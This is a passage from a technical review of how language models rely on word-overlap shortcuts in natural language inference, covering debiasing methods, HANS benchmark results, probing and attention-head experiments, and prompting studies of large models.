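In the example above, a supporting pair then has a weight of 0.10 and a contradicting pair has a weight of 0.95, so nine supporting pairs count about as much as one contradicting pair. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) raises this weight to an adjustable power, a method it calls *debiased focal loss*, and reports a gain of 7.4 points on HANS.

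With all these methods, the main model no longer needs to solve the pairs that the bias-only model handles well, so it has less to learn from. Clark and colleagues would prefer a method that made the model solve those pairs in some other way. Reweighting also cannot create examples. When they added an artificial cue to MNLI that left hardly any pairs free of bias, the weights were nearly uniform and the method had little effect.

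### Learning when to trust the shortcut

The product of experts assumes that, once the label is known, the shortcut carries no information about the rest of the sentence pair, but it often does. The main model may be able to detect that the shortcut will be unreliable on a certain kind of sentence, and it can then exploit how the two models' predictions are combined.

Clark and colleagues showed this using two tokens. The first matched the label 90% of the time on most training pairs and was random on the rest. The second marked which kind of pair it was. On pairs marked as random, the main model learned to disfavor the label the first token indicated, cancelling the bias-only model's contribution. It assigned that label an average probability of only 22.5%, when an unbiased model would have assigned it a third.

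Their remedy, *learned-mixin*, lets the main model decide how much the bias-only model counts for each pair *x*:

p̂ = softmax(log p_main + g(x) log p_bias).

When g(x) is 1, this is the ordinary product, and when it is 0, the bias-only model has no effect. On the artificial data, the model learned to set g(x) to almost exactly 0 for the pairs with a random token, and the leaning disappeared. But on other tasks it sometimes set g(x) close to 0 everywhere and learned the shortcut itself, so Clark and colleagues added a penalty for ignoring the bias-only model. Min and colleagues list this version as Learned-Mixin + H, where H stands for entropy, which the penalty keeps low.

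### Pairs that a model keeps forgetting

These methods work only if someone has already identified the shortcut. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) presents a method that tries to find the informative pairs without that knowledge. It looks for *forgettable* pairs, which a model gets right in one training epoch and wrong in a later one, or never gets right at all. These should include many pairs on which the common shortcuts fail. The method then fine-tunes a pretrained model on the forgettable pairs so that they dominate its training. In the most successful version, a small recurrent network (a BiLSTM) identifies the forgettable pairs and BERT then trains on them.

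### How much the methods gain on HANS

Min and colleagues collected the published results for BERT. The three figures in each of the last two columns are for overlap, subsequence and constituent pairs.

| Method | All of HANS | Entailed pairs right | Non-entailed pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 57% | 96 / 99 / 99 | 28 / 5 / 13 |
| DRiFt, hand-made features | 66% | 77 / 71 / 76 | 71 / 41 / 61 |
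| Product of experts | 67% | 94 / 96 / 98 | 62 / 19 / 30 |
| Learned-Mixin + H | 69% | 68 / 84 / 81 | 77 / 45 / 60 |
| Forgettable examples | 74% | 77 / 91 / 93 | 82 / 41 / 61 |

DRiFt and learned-mixin improved accuracy on non-entailed pairs but made many more errors on entailed ones. DRiFt raised accuracy on the non-entailed constituent pairs from 13% to 61%, but lowered it by 23 points on the entailed ones. The product of experts lost almost no accuracy on entailed pairs, but its gains on non-entailed pairs were smaller. The forgettable-examples method had the best balance of gains and losses, losing 19 points on the entailed overlap pairs and only 6 to 8 on the other entailed pairs.

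In this table, BERT averaged 54% on the subsequence pairs and 57.5% on the constituent pairs after 1,215 subject/object inversions were added to MNLI, almost the same as before. Training on forgettable examples raised those averages to 66% and 77% without adding any sentences. MNLI must therefore contain some evidence against the two narrower heuristics, scattered across pairs that ordinary training treats as noise.

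### Baselines, tuning and luck

The overall gains of 9 to 17 points are measured against the 57% in the table, which is the average of the 100 runs. The methods' own papers often used a BERT baseline that scored higher. Clark and colleagues' unmodified model scored 62.4% on HANS, so the gains in their own experiments were smaller.

| Clark and colleagues' BERT | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.4% | 84.2% |
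| Reweighting | 69.2% | 83.5% |
| Product of experts | 67.9% | 83.0% |
| Learned-mixin | 64.0% | 84.3% |
| Learned-Mixin + H | 66.2% | 84.0% |

The simplest method did best here. These figures don't match the 69% that Min and colleagues give for Learned-Mixin + H, though that row of their table may describe the reweighted model. The gains listed in *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (2022) imply an even higher baseline of about 64.8% for its own ordinary BERT. Against that baseline, Learned-Mixin + H is only 1.4 points ahead, and the best published version of debiased focal loss is 7.2 points ahead. The difference between this baseline and the 54% in the original HANS study is as large as the improvement most of the methods claim.

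Training time probably explains part of that movement, and perhaps part of the methods' success. DRiFt's BERT trained for eight epochs because it learned slowly, while the ordinary BERT it was compared with trained for four. Since extra epochs have an effect of their own, a fair baseline would also have trained for eight. Bandel and colleagues go further, arguing that any new method should have to beat a large model with sufficient training.

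Then there is selection. Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the entropy penalty by looking at the test set, and they call this an important caveat. The focal-loss study also chose its models by their scores on HANS and cites earlier work that did the same. This matters more than usual when results vary so much from run to run. In the experiments by Tu and colleagues, BERT's overall HANS score had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. If somebody trained five identical models and kept the one with the highest HANS score, it would beat the average by about 4 points, with no new method at all. (That figure assumes normally distributed scores.)

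Some researchers avoid tuning their settings on HANS. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) reuses the settings it chose for a different test, the MNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. But a method's design can also draw on knowledge of HANS. Two of the five inputs to Clark and colleagues' bias-only model are practically the definitions of the lexical overlap and subsequence heuristics. In that case, a gain on HANS shows that training can reduce a model's reliance on a known shortcut, but not whether it would do the same for shortcuts nobody has described. The shortcut may also remain in the model. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) found it easier to extract from the internal vectors after debiasing.

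### Telling the model about the task in words

The plain-language guidance that *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* adds to training also works through the loss, by a method called Contrastive Prior Steering (CPS). The training program computes three losses for each labelled pair. L₀ is the ordinary one. For L₊, a correct statement of the task precedes the pair, telling the model to use the full meaning of both sentences and not to answer *entailment* merely because the hypothesis repeats words, a subsequence or a constituent of the premise. For L₋, a misleading statement recommends exactly those heuristics. The total is

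L = L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋),

where λ and γ set the strength of the additions. Because the last term has a minus sign, the model gains by becoming *less* likely to give the right label when the instructions tell it to follow overlap. Neither statement appears at test time.

The paper trained two language models on only 1,000 MNLI pairs, with the neutral and contradiction labels merged, and did not use HANS to choose settings. "Statement in the input" means ordinary training with the correct statement in front of every pair.

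| Model | Training | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | MNLI (genres seen in training / new genres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 99.9% | 39.2% | 92.0% / 93.3% |
| | Statement in the input | 98.9% | 42.3% | 91.7% / 92.4% |
| | CPS | 98.7% | 47.5% | 91.5% / 93.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary | 99.2% | 45.1% | 92.8% / 93.2% |
| | Statement in the input | 99.5% | 43.4% | 92.8% / 93.4% |
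| | CPS | 99.0% | 50.3% | 92.9% / 94.6% |

CPS lowered scores on the entailed pairs by about 1 point or less. It raised them modestly on the non-entailed pairs, though the paper doesn't report how much these scores vary between runs. Still, a random sample of 1,000 MNLI pairs would contain only one or two non-entailments with full overlap, even by the generous count of 727. The improvement must therefore come partly from the statements, which explicitly describe the three HANS heuristics. Like the bias-only models, CPS requires someone to have already found the shortcut.

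### How much signal MNLI contains

CPS adds information from outside the dataset. The other methods in this section rely on MNLI's own pairs, and their results show that those pairs contain some of the needed information. Models seldom learn it through ordinary fine-tuning, though in the best of the 100 BERT runs the model learned a good deal of it by chance.

A model's pretraining also affects what it can learn from the data. Clark and colleagues applied the same methods to a recurrent network that, unlike BERT, had no pretraining on whole sentences. Its HANS score rose from 50.6% to 53.7% at best. Tu's group found much the same with an untrained version of BERT, which stayed at chance after up to 20 epochs on all of MNLI's contradicting examples. The rare pairs help a network that has already learned a good deal about English, which fits the missed connection hypothesis.

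The passive is the exception, since none of the 100 runs learned to handle it. Experiments that measure only a model's answers can't show whether this failure comes from MNLI or from BERT's pretraining.

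## Whether syntactic information is present inside the models

The missed connection and representational inadequacy hypotheses differ on what BERT's internal vectors contain. Researchers often study this kind of question with a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's vectors as input and predicts a property of the sentence, such as which noun is the subject. They normally keep the model's weights fixed and train only the probe. Ravishankar and colleagues used a probe to recover word order from a network pretrained on shuffled text.

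### What a probe can show

If a probe finds the subject in sentences it wasn't trained on, the model's vectors carry information about the subject, but the model may not use that information.

A probe's success may also come partly from the probe itself, which learns from labelled examples and can memorize them. Warstadt and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers scored perfectly on random labels when the training and test data came from the same source. A probe's failure is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since the model may encode it in a form that a small classifier can't extract.

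Accuracy also doesn't show how many examples the probe needed. If one probe reaches 95% after 50 examples and a probe for another property reaches it after 5,000, the first property is easier to extract from the vectors. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difference by imagining that one person has to send the labels to another who already has the vectors. Sending a label takes −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the probe gives to that label. A guess at 50% takes one bit, and a correct prediction at 90% takes about 0.15. The labels are sent in blocks, and the probe trains on the blocks already sent, so the total (the *minimum description length*, or MDL) is low when the probe learns the property from few examples. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* uses MDL to measure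 extractability in debiased models.

### Early evidence that BERT encodes syntax

Some of the first evidence came from BERT's own predictions, without a probe. *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (Goldberg, 2019) tested whether BERT makes verbs agree with their subjects. English requires "The managers near the scientist sleep", not "sleeps", so a model has to match the verb to "managers" rather than the nearer noun. The test used natural sentences, handwritten ones, and sentences in which random words of the same grammatical type replaced the content words, so that meaning couldn't help. BERT did very well on all of them. *Does BERT agree?* (2019) extended the test to more languages and more kinds of agreement, and found that performance fell only slightly with more distance between the agreeing words or more distracting nouns.

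A model that connects "sleep" with "managers" has the information to reject the hypothesis "The scientist slept". BERT fine-tuned on MNLI usually accepts such hypotheses, as would be expected if the connection exists but the NLI classifier doesn't use it.

Agreement tests provide much less evidence about whether a model can interpret the passive. In "The senators were helped by the managers", the verb agrees with "the senators", but it was the managers who helped. A model could get every agreement right without representing who helped whom.

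*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) reports that a 2019 probing study by Tenney and colleagues recovered semantic roles, such as the doer of an action and the thing acted on, from BERT with over 90% accuracy. A probe could reach a high average like this and still fail on sentences about lawyers and actors, because in most ordinary text it can guess the roles from the words alone.

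### Probe scores and behaviour in 32 models

If a probe measures syntactic knowledge that a model uses, models with higher probe scores should do better on tests of grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) looked for this relationship in 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters.

One of their three syntax probes was the *structural probe*, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019. It looks for a dependency tree, in which each word has a direct link to the word it depends on. In "The managers near the scientist resigned", one link joins "managers" to "resigned", while "scientist" is two links away from "resigned" despite standing next to it. The probe learns a matrix *B* such that

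‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² ≈ *d*ᵢⱼ,

where *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the vectors of two words and *d*ᵢⱼ is the number of links between them. Joining the words with the smallest predicted distances gives a tree, and the score is the share of correct links it recovers. In the 3-billion-parameter version of the model T5, most layers scored poorly, but the best one recovered over 70% of the links.

To measure behaviour, Agarwal and colleagues used BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, and a model gets the pair right if it gives that sentence the higher probability.

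The structural probe's scores explained about 5% of the differences in BLiMP accuracy between models, which was not statistically significant (adjusted *R*² of 0.049, *p* = 0.117). The other two syntax probes explained even less. For subject-verb agreement, where one would expect a parse tree to matter most, the structural probe explained less than 1%. Two of the probes did predict performance on matching words like "herself" to the right noun. But a control probe, trained only to recover similarities in word meaning, predicted performance on irregular word forms, so an isolated correlation of this kind may mean little.

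For four difficult sets, they also checked sentence by sentence whether the structural probe found the link that seemed most relevant, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the sets, most models had a mismatch 40–60% of the time, meaning that the probe found the link or the model judged the sentence pair correctly, but not both. Two unrelated coin flips would disagree about as often.

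These results weaken one argument for the missed connection hypothesis, that BERT must have a usable parse tree because a probe can extract one. A model may not rely on the tree a probe finds, even when it gets the grammar right. But the results don't support representational inadequacy either, because the models generally did well on BLiMP and so must have much of the relevant knowledge in some form.

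Thirty-two models are also a small sample for detecting a moderate relationship. The published figures correspond to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.57. Agarwal and colleagues do not report this interval, which was calculated from their published regression. They didn't test NLI or alter the vectors to see how the answers changed.

### When two features compete

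Lovering and colleagues tested whether one can predict which of two features a model will use when it can extract both. They call the feature that really determines the label the *target* and the shortcut the *spurious* feature. Their prediction was that a model needs less evidence against the shortcut when the target is easier to extract. They measured relative extractability as

MDL(spurious) / MDL(target),

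which is high when the target is comparatively easy.

They first trained a small recurrent network to classify lists of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always the presence of a 2. When the target was the presence of a 1, the ratio was about 1.26, and the network stopped relying on the 2 once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the shortcut. When the target was that the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was 0.001, and the network kept making errors even when a large share of the examples contradicted the shortcut. Both targets predicted the training labels perfectly.

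They then fine-tuned pretrained models to judge whether sentences were grammatical. In one task, the target was whether a negation properly covers the word "ever", and the shortcut was whether the sentence contains a negation at all:

- "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical.
- "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is not, though it does contain a negation.

Across 20 such tasks, they recorded the smallest share of contradicting examples at which a model became almost perfect. The rank correlation between that share and relative extractability was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa and −0.67 for T5. When the target was easier to extract than the shortcut, models tended to learn the right rule without seeing any contradicting examples. BERT could learn every target when no shortcut competed with it, so its failures came from the competition.

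Word overlap is presumably much easier to extract than who did what, since it only requires matching words. MNLI also has few examples that contradict the overlap shortcut, only 0.07% of the training set by McCoy's count. That is less than the smallest nonzero share that Lovering and colleagues tested. The comparison is rough, because their shortcut appeared in at least half of the training examples, while full overlap appears in fewer than 1% of MNLI's. Lovering and colleagues also didn't run the experiment on NLI.

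An ordinary probe keeps the network frozen, but they measured extractability by letting the whole network change while it learned each feature. The result therefore shows that how quickly a network learns a feature on its own predicts how readily it learns that feature when another feature competes with it. This is useful, but less surprising than a link between frozen vectors and later behaviour would be. They acknowledge that they haven't shown extractability to be the cause, and suggest testing this by changing extractability before fine-tuning, perhaps by training the model to parse.

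*Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021) similarly connects probing to inductive bias, in response to criticism that ordinary probes can give paradoxical results.

### How much text it takes to prefer syntax

Warstadt and colleagues tested how a preference for syntactic features develops with pretraining. They pretrained RoBERTa on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, with three models for each amount, and compared these models with the released version, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

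They first fine-tuned each model on nine *control tasks*, each with a single feature to learn. Most models did almost perfectly, although those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words struggled with two of the four linguistic features. The models therefore needed fairly little text to learn to represent the features.

The 20 ambiguous tasks came next, each pairing a linguistic feature with a surface feature, such as sentence length. On test sentences where the two features disagreed, a score of 1 meant the model always followed the linguistic feature, −1 meant it always followed the surface feature, and 0 meant it favoured neither.

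Only the released RoBERTa showed a consistent preference for linguistic features, and it still followed the surface feature much of the time. The other models mostly followed the surface feature, even though many of them could represent the linguistic feature well.

Adding a few training examples on which only the linguistic rule worked could change this, and models with more pretraining needed fewer of them:

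| Words of pretraining | Share of such examples at which models switched to the linguistic rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million | not reliably, even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | already partly switched at 0% |

In one task, the linguistic feature was an irregular past-tense verb and the surface feature was title-style capitalization. The released RoBERTa needed ten examples in 10,000 to adopt the linguistic rule, while the models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100.

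Two differences besides the amount of training text could each explain part of the released RoBERTa's advantage. The models trained on less text were sometimes smaller, and their text came only from Wikipedia and books, while the released RoBERTa was also trained on news and web pages.

The preference also depended on the pair of features. Most models ignored sentence length even without corrective examples, but capitalization was very hard for them to ignore. The experiment didn't include word overlap between two sentences as a surface feature, so it doesn't show how easily models would ignore it. Warstadt and colleagues expect NLI to need more pretraining than their tasks, because it combines syntax with word meaning and world knowledge.

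These results fit the missed connection hypothesis. The shares in the table are in the same range as that of Min and colleagues' set of 405 inversions, which is about 0.1% of the size of MNLI.

### Switching off attention heads

Probes and competing features don't show how a fine-tuned NLI model arrives at its answer. To study this, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, removed parts of BERT after training it on MNLI. They had trained it long enough to reject 86.7% of the subject/object swaps in HANS, so it had partly overcome the overlap heuristic.

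They searched for *subnetworks*, meaning sets of BERT's components that give nearly the same answers as the whole model on ordinary pairs. To remove an attention head, they replaced its output with its average over the training data, so that it no longer depended on the particular sentence. They kept all the remaining weights fixed.

Twelve searches that each removed half the components produced subnetworks with MNLI accuracy within three points of the full model's, but their HANS results differed widely. One subnetwork rejected 41.4% of the swaps but only 18.0% of the non-entailed clauses after "if", while another rejected 19.5% of the swaps and 50.2% of the clauses. Subnetworks with 70% of the components removed still scored 74–76% on MNLI but failed almost completely on HANS.

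The same nine of BERT's 144 heads appeared in all of the subnetworks, including those that followed the heuristics most closely. If each of the sparser subnetworks had kept a random 30% of the heads, the expected number common to all twelve would have been less than 0.0001. This overlap is evidence against the idea that BERT contains separate circuits for the shortcut and for a better rule, and that training determines which one the model uses. If that were so, the subnetworks should have had little in common.

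Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine heads the *heuristic core*. Four of them mainly link words that occur in both sentences. The core was in place before BERT started to improve on HANS, and BERT improved as it began to use more heads.

Removing the core strengthens the heuristic on swaps, even though removal would be an obvious way to eliminate it. The table gives accuracy on MNLI and on non-entailed HANS pairs.

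| Heads switched off | MNLI | Subject/object swap | Prepositional phrase | Clause after "believed" and similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 73.5% | 33.4% |
| One outside the core (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% | 73.1% | 34.1% |
| Head 0 in layer 4 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 41.8% | 12.7% |
| That head and two others in the core | 80.4% | 3.6% | 11.1% | 4.7% |

A single head accounts for 41 points on the swaps and less than half a point on MNLI. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the heads outside the core build on what the core computes. This makes sense for swaps, because a model has to match "lawyer" in one sentence with "lawyer" in the other before it can detect that the lawyer has changed from the one seeing to the one being seen.

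Switching off one head in the core, in layer 10, raised accuracy on the non-entailed clauses after "if" from 33.0% to 41.1%, but lowered accuracy on MNLI by 1.8 points, so not every head in the core helps in this way.

The experiment identifies which heads matter but not what the later heads compute from the matched words. They might track grammatical roles, or only whether a noun has moved to the other side of the verb. The table also has no entailed pairs, so part of the drop could come from BERT predicting *entailment* more often in general.

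Bhaskar and colleagues ran a parallel experiment on paraphrases, training BERT on Quora Question Pairs. They found eight heads common to all its subnetworks, five of which were also in the MNLI core. They suggest that these heads may already match repeated words before fine-tuning. If so, this could be where the shortcut comes from, and it would be hard for BERT to learn to use a less accessible feature instead. The findings also held for RoBERTa and GPT-2, but Bhaskar and colleagues warn against assuming that they hold for models with 7 billion parameters or more.

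### Turning syntax-related heads up

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) ran the opposite kind of intervention. They studied sentences in which a word like "who" stands for something missing later in the sentence. "The man knows who the teacher liked" is complete, but after "The man knows that the teacher liked", the reader expects another word, such as "her".

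To find the heads responsible, they used *activation patching*. They ran a model on both sentences, copied one head's output from the first run into the second, and measured how far the prediction changed. In Pythia 1B, a language model with a billion parameters, the same three heads accounted for most of the effect across seven constructions. Multiplying these heads' outputs by up to 1.5 improved scores on many of the related BLiMP tests. It also improved scores on agreement tests, but only where a prepositional phrase or relative clause contained a distracting noun, as in "the managers near the scientist".

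They then tried the same thing on HANS with Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-following model from Google, by scaling the attention heads that handle such sentences.

| Multiplier | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 51.6% |
| 1.0 (unmodified) | 52.3% |
| 1.2 | 53.5% |
| 1.5 | 54.9% |

Accuracy rises steadily with the multiplier, which fits the idea that the heads carry useful information. But the gain over the unmodified model is only 2.6 points, and the best score is close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each score comes from one run, and Kumon and Yanaka report no comparison in which they amplified other heads on HANS. They also report only overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether the gain came from relative clauses and prepositional phrases, where these heads should matter most. At best, the experiment hints that Gemma has syntactic information that it underuses.

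### Supplying the structure from outside

McCoy's tree-based model received a parse of every sentence but still labeled most of the non-entailed HANS pairs as entailed. This is early evidence against the idea that models fail because they lack syntactic information, since providing that information should then help.

*When Does Meaning Backfire?* provides another test, using meaning graphs that an automatic parser produced in a notation called Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR). It trains BERT on MNLI with the graph written out as text, with the graph encoded by a separate network, or with the graph in place of the sentence. The results are averages over ten runs.

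| Input | MNLI | HANS | Entailed HANS pairs accepted | Non-entailed HANS pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 84% | 52% | 97% | 93% |
| Sentences and graphs as text | 83% | 47% | 10% | 16% |
| Sentences and encoded graphs | 84% | 49% | 12% | 14% |
| Graphs only | 74% | 51% | 99% | 97% |

(The last two columns were calculated from the published accuracies and the share of pairs labelled *entailment*, so they are approximate.)

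No version could usefully distinguish entailed from non-entailed pairs. Adding graphs to the sentences made BERT predict non-entailment more often, but this shift was, if anything, slightly larger on the pairs it should have accepted. In the bottom row, BERT accepted almost every pair even though the graphs label the roles explicitly, presumably because the two graphs still shared most of their words and BERT could use that overlap as a shortcut, as it can with sentences.

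Missing information could still be the problem despite this result. BERT was pretrained on ordinary text, not AMR, so it may have been unable to interpret the notation. The parser also makes mistakes, and the study chose it for ease of use over others with higher reported accuracy. Most importantly, BERT still learned from MNLI, which does very little to encourage the use of roles, however clearly the input marks them. The missed connection hypothesis predicts this null result, but the same result would occur if BERT lacked the information and couldn't extract it from the graphs.

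Even a gain would have been ambiguous because, by Lovering's account, writing the roles into the input could help a model that already represents them by making them easier to extract. A fairer test would add both the graphs and enough role-swapped training pairs to make the graphs worth using, then compare the result with that of training on the same pairs without graphs.

### Present, but harder to use than overlap

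This evidence favors the missed connection hypothesis for active sentences. BERT handles agreement across distracting nouns before any training on NLI data, and with enough training on MNLI it rejects most subject/object swaps. The support is indirect because fine-tuning changes BERT's vectors and could have created some of the information the model later used.

The experiments on competing features also make the two hypotheses less distinct. Syntactic information can be present in a model and still take much longer to extract than word overlap. In that case, models fail to learn the connection between syntax and inference from MNLI partly because pretraining left the syntactic information hard to extract, and either more examples that contradict the word-overlap heuristic or more pretraining should help.

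The passive remains unexplained because neither the agreement tests nor the 90% figure for semantic roles isolates it. Bhaskar and colleagues concentrated on four constructions that BERT had learned relatively well, and the passive wasn't among them. One could use BERT's vectors from before fine-tuning to measure how easily a probe finds the doer in active and passive sentences with interchangeable nouns. If the doer proved much harder to find in the passive sentences, this would be the first direct support for the representational inadequacy hypothesis on the construction where it is most plausible.

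## Large language models given the task in a prompt

Most of the models in the experiments so far learned NLI from thousands of labelled pairs. A large language model can attempt the task without that training. It receives a *prompt*, which contains the instructions, the premise and the hypothesis as ordinary text, and continues the text with an answer. If the prompt also contains a few solved examples, the model can learn the task from them without changing its parameters, which researchers call *in-context learning*.

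MNLI's imbalance between supporting and contradicting examples does not directly shape a model that is given the task in a prompt, but it may still affect the model indirectly. The solved examples in the prompt often come from MNLI. Many models have also gone through *instruction tuning*, which is further training on a wide range of tasks written as instructions, and the data for it can include NLI pairs. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, a 2024 survey, lists overlap between premise and hypothesis among the cues that models pick up from the examples in a prompt.

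### HANS accuracy and the number of examples

In 2022, Microsoft and NVIDIA tested their 530-billion-parameter model Megatron-Turing NLG on HANS. It scored 51.6% with no examples in the prompt, 60.0% with one and 73.2% with several.

Poor handling of syntax only partly explains the model's near-chance score without examples. The model also put about 30% of its probability on words other than the two permitted answers, and it strongly preferred one permitted answer to the other. Adding two examples solved the first problem and reduced the second. Correcting for the model's remaining preferences raised accuracy to 78.6%. This correction would not have helped if the model had scored entailed and non-entailed pairs alike, so the model must already have been distinguishing many of them.

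The examples in the prompt came from different HANS templates than the pair being tested. Accuracy rose substantially with the number of examples when they could share the pair's template, but otherwise only the largest and best-trained versions gained from having more than a few. BERT behaved similarly when McCoy's group withheld templates from its training data.

*Lost in Inference* tested six newer models in 2024, three from Meta's Llama 3.1 family and three from Mistral. All were base models, which have had pretraining but no instruction tuning. They did poorly on HANS without examples in the prompt and much better with one. Accuracy improved only slightly after three or four examples and levelled off at around ten. Larger models did better, with the 405-billion-parameter Llama ahead of the 70-billion and 8-billion versions.

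HANS has been public since 2019, so its sentences may be in a model's pretraining data. To check, the study trained two Llama-style models from scratch and found almost no eight-token sequences that occurred in both HANS and the training text. This is reassuring about those two models, but the check didn't cover instruction-tuning data or the training data of commercial models, which outsiders can't inspect.

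### Scores on each half of HANS

*In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) tested ten models on 600 HANS pairs, with eight MNLI examples in the prompt, and reported results for each label separately. It also tested *chain-of-thought* prompting, in which the examples include written reasoning. Seven of the models scored as follows.

| Model | Direct answer: entailed / non-entailed pairs right | With written reasoning: entailed / non-entailed pairs right |
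|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 56% / 82% | 99% / 2% |
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | 92% / 81% | 97% / 59% |
| GPT-4 | 97% / 64% | 97% / 58% |
| PaLM | 98% / 60% | 99% / 55% |
| Flan-PaLM | 100% / 39% | 100% / 46% |
| Llama 2 | 94% / 68% | 98% / 51% |
| CodeLlama | 89% / 69% | 68% / 79% |

When answering directly, every model in the table did much better on the non-entailed pairs than BERT did after ordinary fine-tuning, but most still leaned towards answering *entailment*. Each percentage is based on 300 pairs, so differences of about five points could be due to chance.

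The most informative comparison is between PaLM and Flan-PaLM, the same 540-billion-parameter Google model before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 60% to 39%. The Flan instruction data include a version of SNLI, so tuning may have brought back the overlap shortcut. It might also have made the model more likely to predict entailment in general. Mueller and colleagues didn't test which explanation is correct.

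Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran a larger comparison in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, both with no examples and with three random ones from MNLI. The table gives accuracy on entailed and then non-entailed pairs, averaged over the three heuristics. (The averages were calculated from their separate scores.)

| Model | No examples | Three MNLI examples | No examples, step-by-step reasoning |
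|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96% / 85% | 94% / 88% | 96% / 85% |
| Gemini-Pro | 83% / 65% | 95% / 53% | 70% / 70% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 65% / 61% | 94% / 24% | 73% / 57% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 70B | 69% / 43% | 100% / 3% | 72% / 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 54% / 82% | 77% / 63% | 77% / 72% |

Three MNLI examples in the prompt raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs from 56.7% to 61.7%, but its accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs fell from 61% to 24%. Fine-tuning also improves MNLI scores and increases reliance on overlap, both by larger amounts. Llama 2 Chat came to label nearly every HANS pair *entailment*. It wasn't giving that answer to every question, since it still got 57.8% of ordinary MNLI pairs right, and a constant answer would have scored about a third.

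The three examples probably didn't teach the models the overlap heuristic from scratch, because full overlap is so rare in MNLI that most prompts wouldn't have contained a case of it. The bias must have had another source, as it must have when BERT acquired it from a few dozen examples.

GPT-4 was much less affected. With no examples in the prompt, it rejected 100% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, but only 73.5% of the subsequence pairs and 80.0% of the constituent pairs. A model that merely matched words would fail on all three, so GPT-4's errors look more like the result of the narrower heuristics, or of trouble with particular constructions.

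The overlap pairs include the passive, which none of the 100 BERT runs learned to handle. Yuan and colleagues drew equally from each template, so a fifth of the non-entailed pairs that GPT-4 rejected were passives. GPT-4 also accepted 96.7% of the entailed overlap pairs. Even if all its errors on the entailed pairs were on passives, it would have got more than 80% of the entailed passives right. A language model can therefore handle the passive, but GPT-4 differs from BERT in so many ways that we can't tell from this what BERT lacked.

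### How much depends on the prompt

The two studies got different results for GPT-4 and Llama 2. GPT-4 got 64% of the non-entailed pairs right with Mueller's eight examples and 88% with Yuan's three. Llama 2 at 70 billion parameters got 68% in the first study and 3% in the second, although Yuan's group used the chat version and Mueller's apparently didn't. Because the prompt wording, choice of examples and model version all differed, we can't tell from these numbers which of them mattered. A score from a single prompt deserves as much caution as one from a single fine-tuning run.

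A later model didn't clearly do better. *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, from June 2025, reports that GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS both with no examples and with five from HANS's training set. The paper gives no separate accuracies for the two labels.

The study also gave GPT-4o the sentences' meaning graphs, which had failed to help BERT. HANS accuracy rose to 87%, and the model answered non-entailment 1,759 more times. The study attributes this to graphs exaggerating small differences between sentences, which makes the model reject more hypotheses, correctly or not. On HANS, though, most of the additional rejections must have been correct. With 15,000 pairs of each label, the published figures imply that accuracy rose by about 11 points on non-entailed pairs and fell by about one on entailed pairs. On MNLI, the same graphs lowered accuracy from 91% to 75%, so rejecting more hypotheses helped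 only where GPT-4o had been accepting too many.

No HANS results split by label have been found for the frontier models of 2025 and 2026, so whether they still fail on any HANS construction is an open question. Some recent small models have HANS scores, such as the Gemma model that Kumon and Yanaka tested, but results from a model with a billion parameters don't show how the largest models perform. Neither do results from GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

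### Does written reasoning help?

Mueller and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting can make models rely more on the overlap heuristics, while Yuan and colleagues conclude that it makes them rely less on shortcuts.

In Mueller's results, the average of the two accuracies fell for nine of the ten models when the prompt included reasoning, so the change was not just a shift between labels. The tenth, Flan-PaLM, improved slightly. GPT-3 fell from 69% to 50.5% and code-davinci-002 from 86.5% to 78%. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored below 10% on both halves with reasoning, probably because it stopped giving usable labels.

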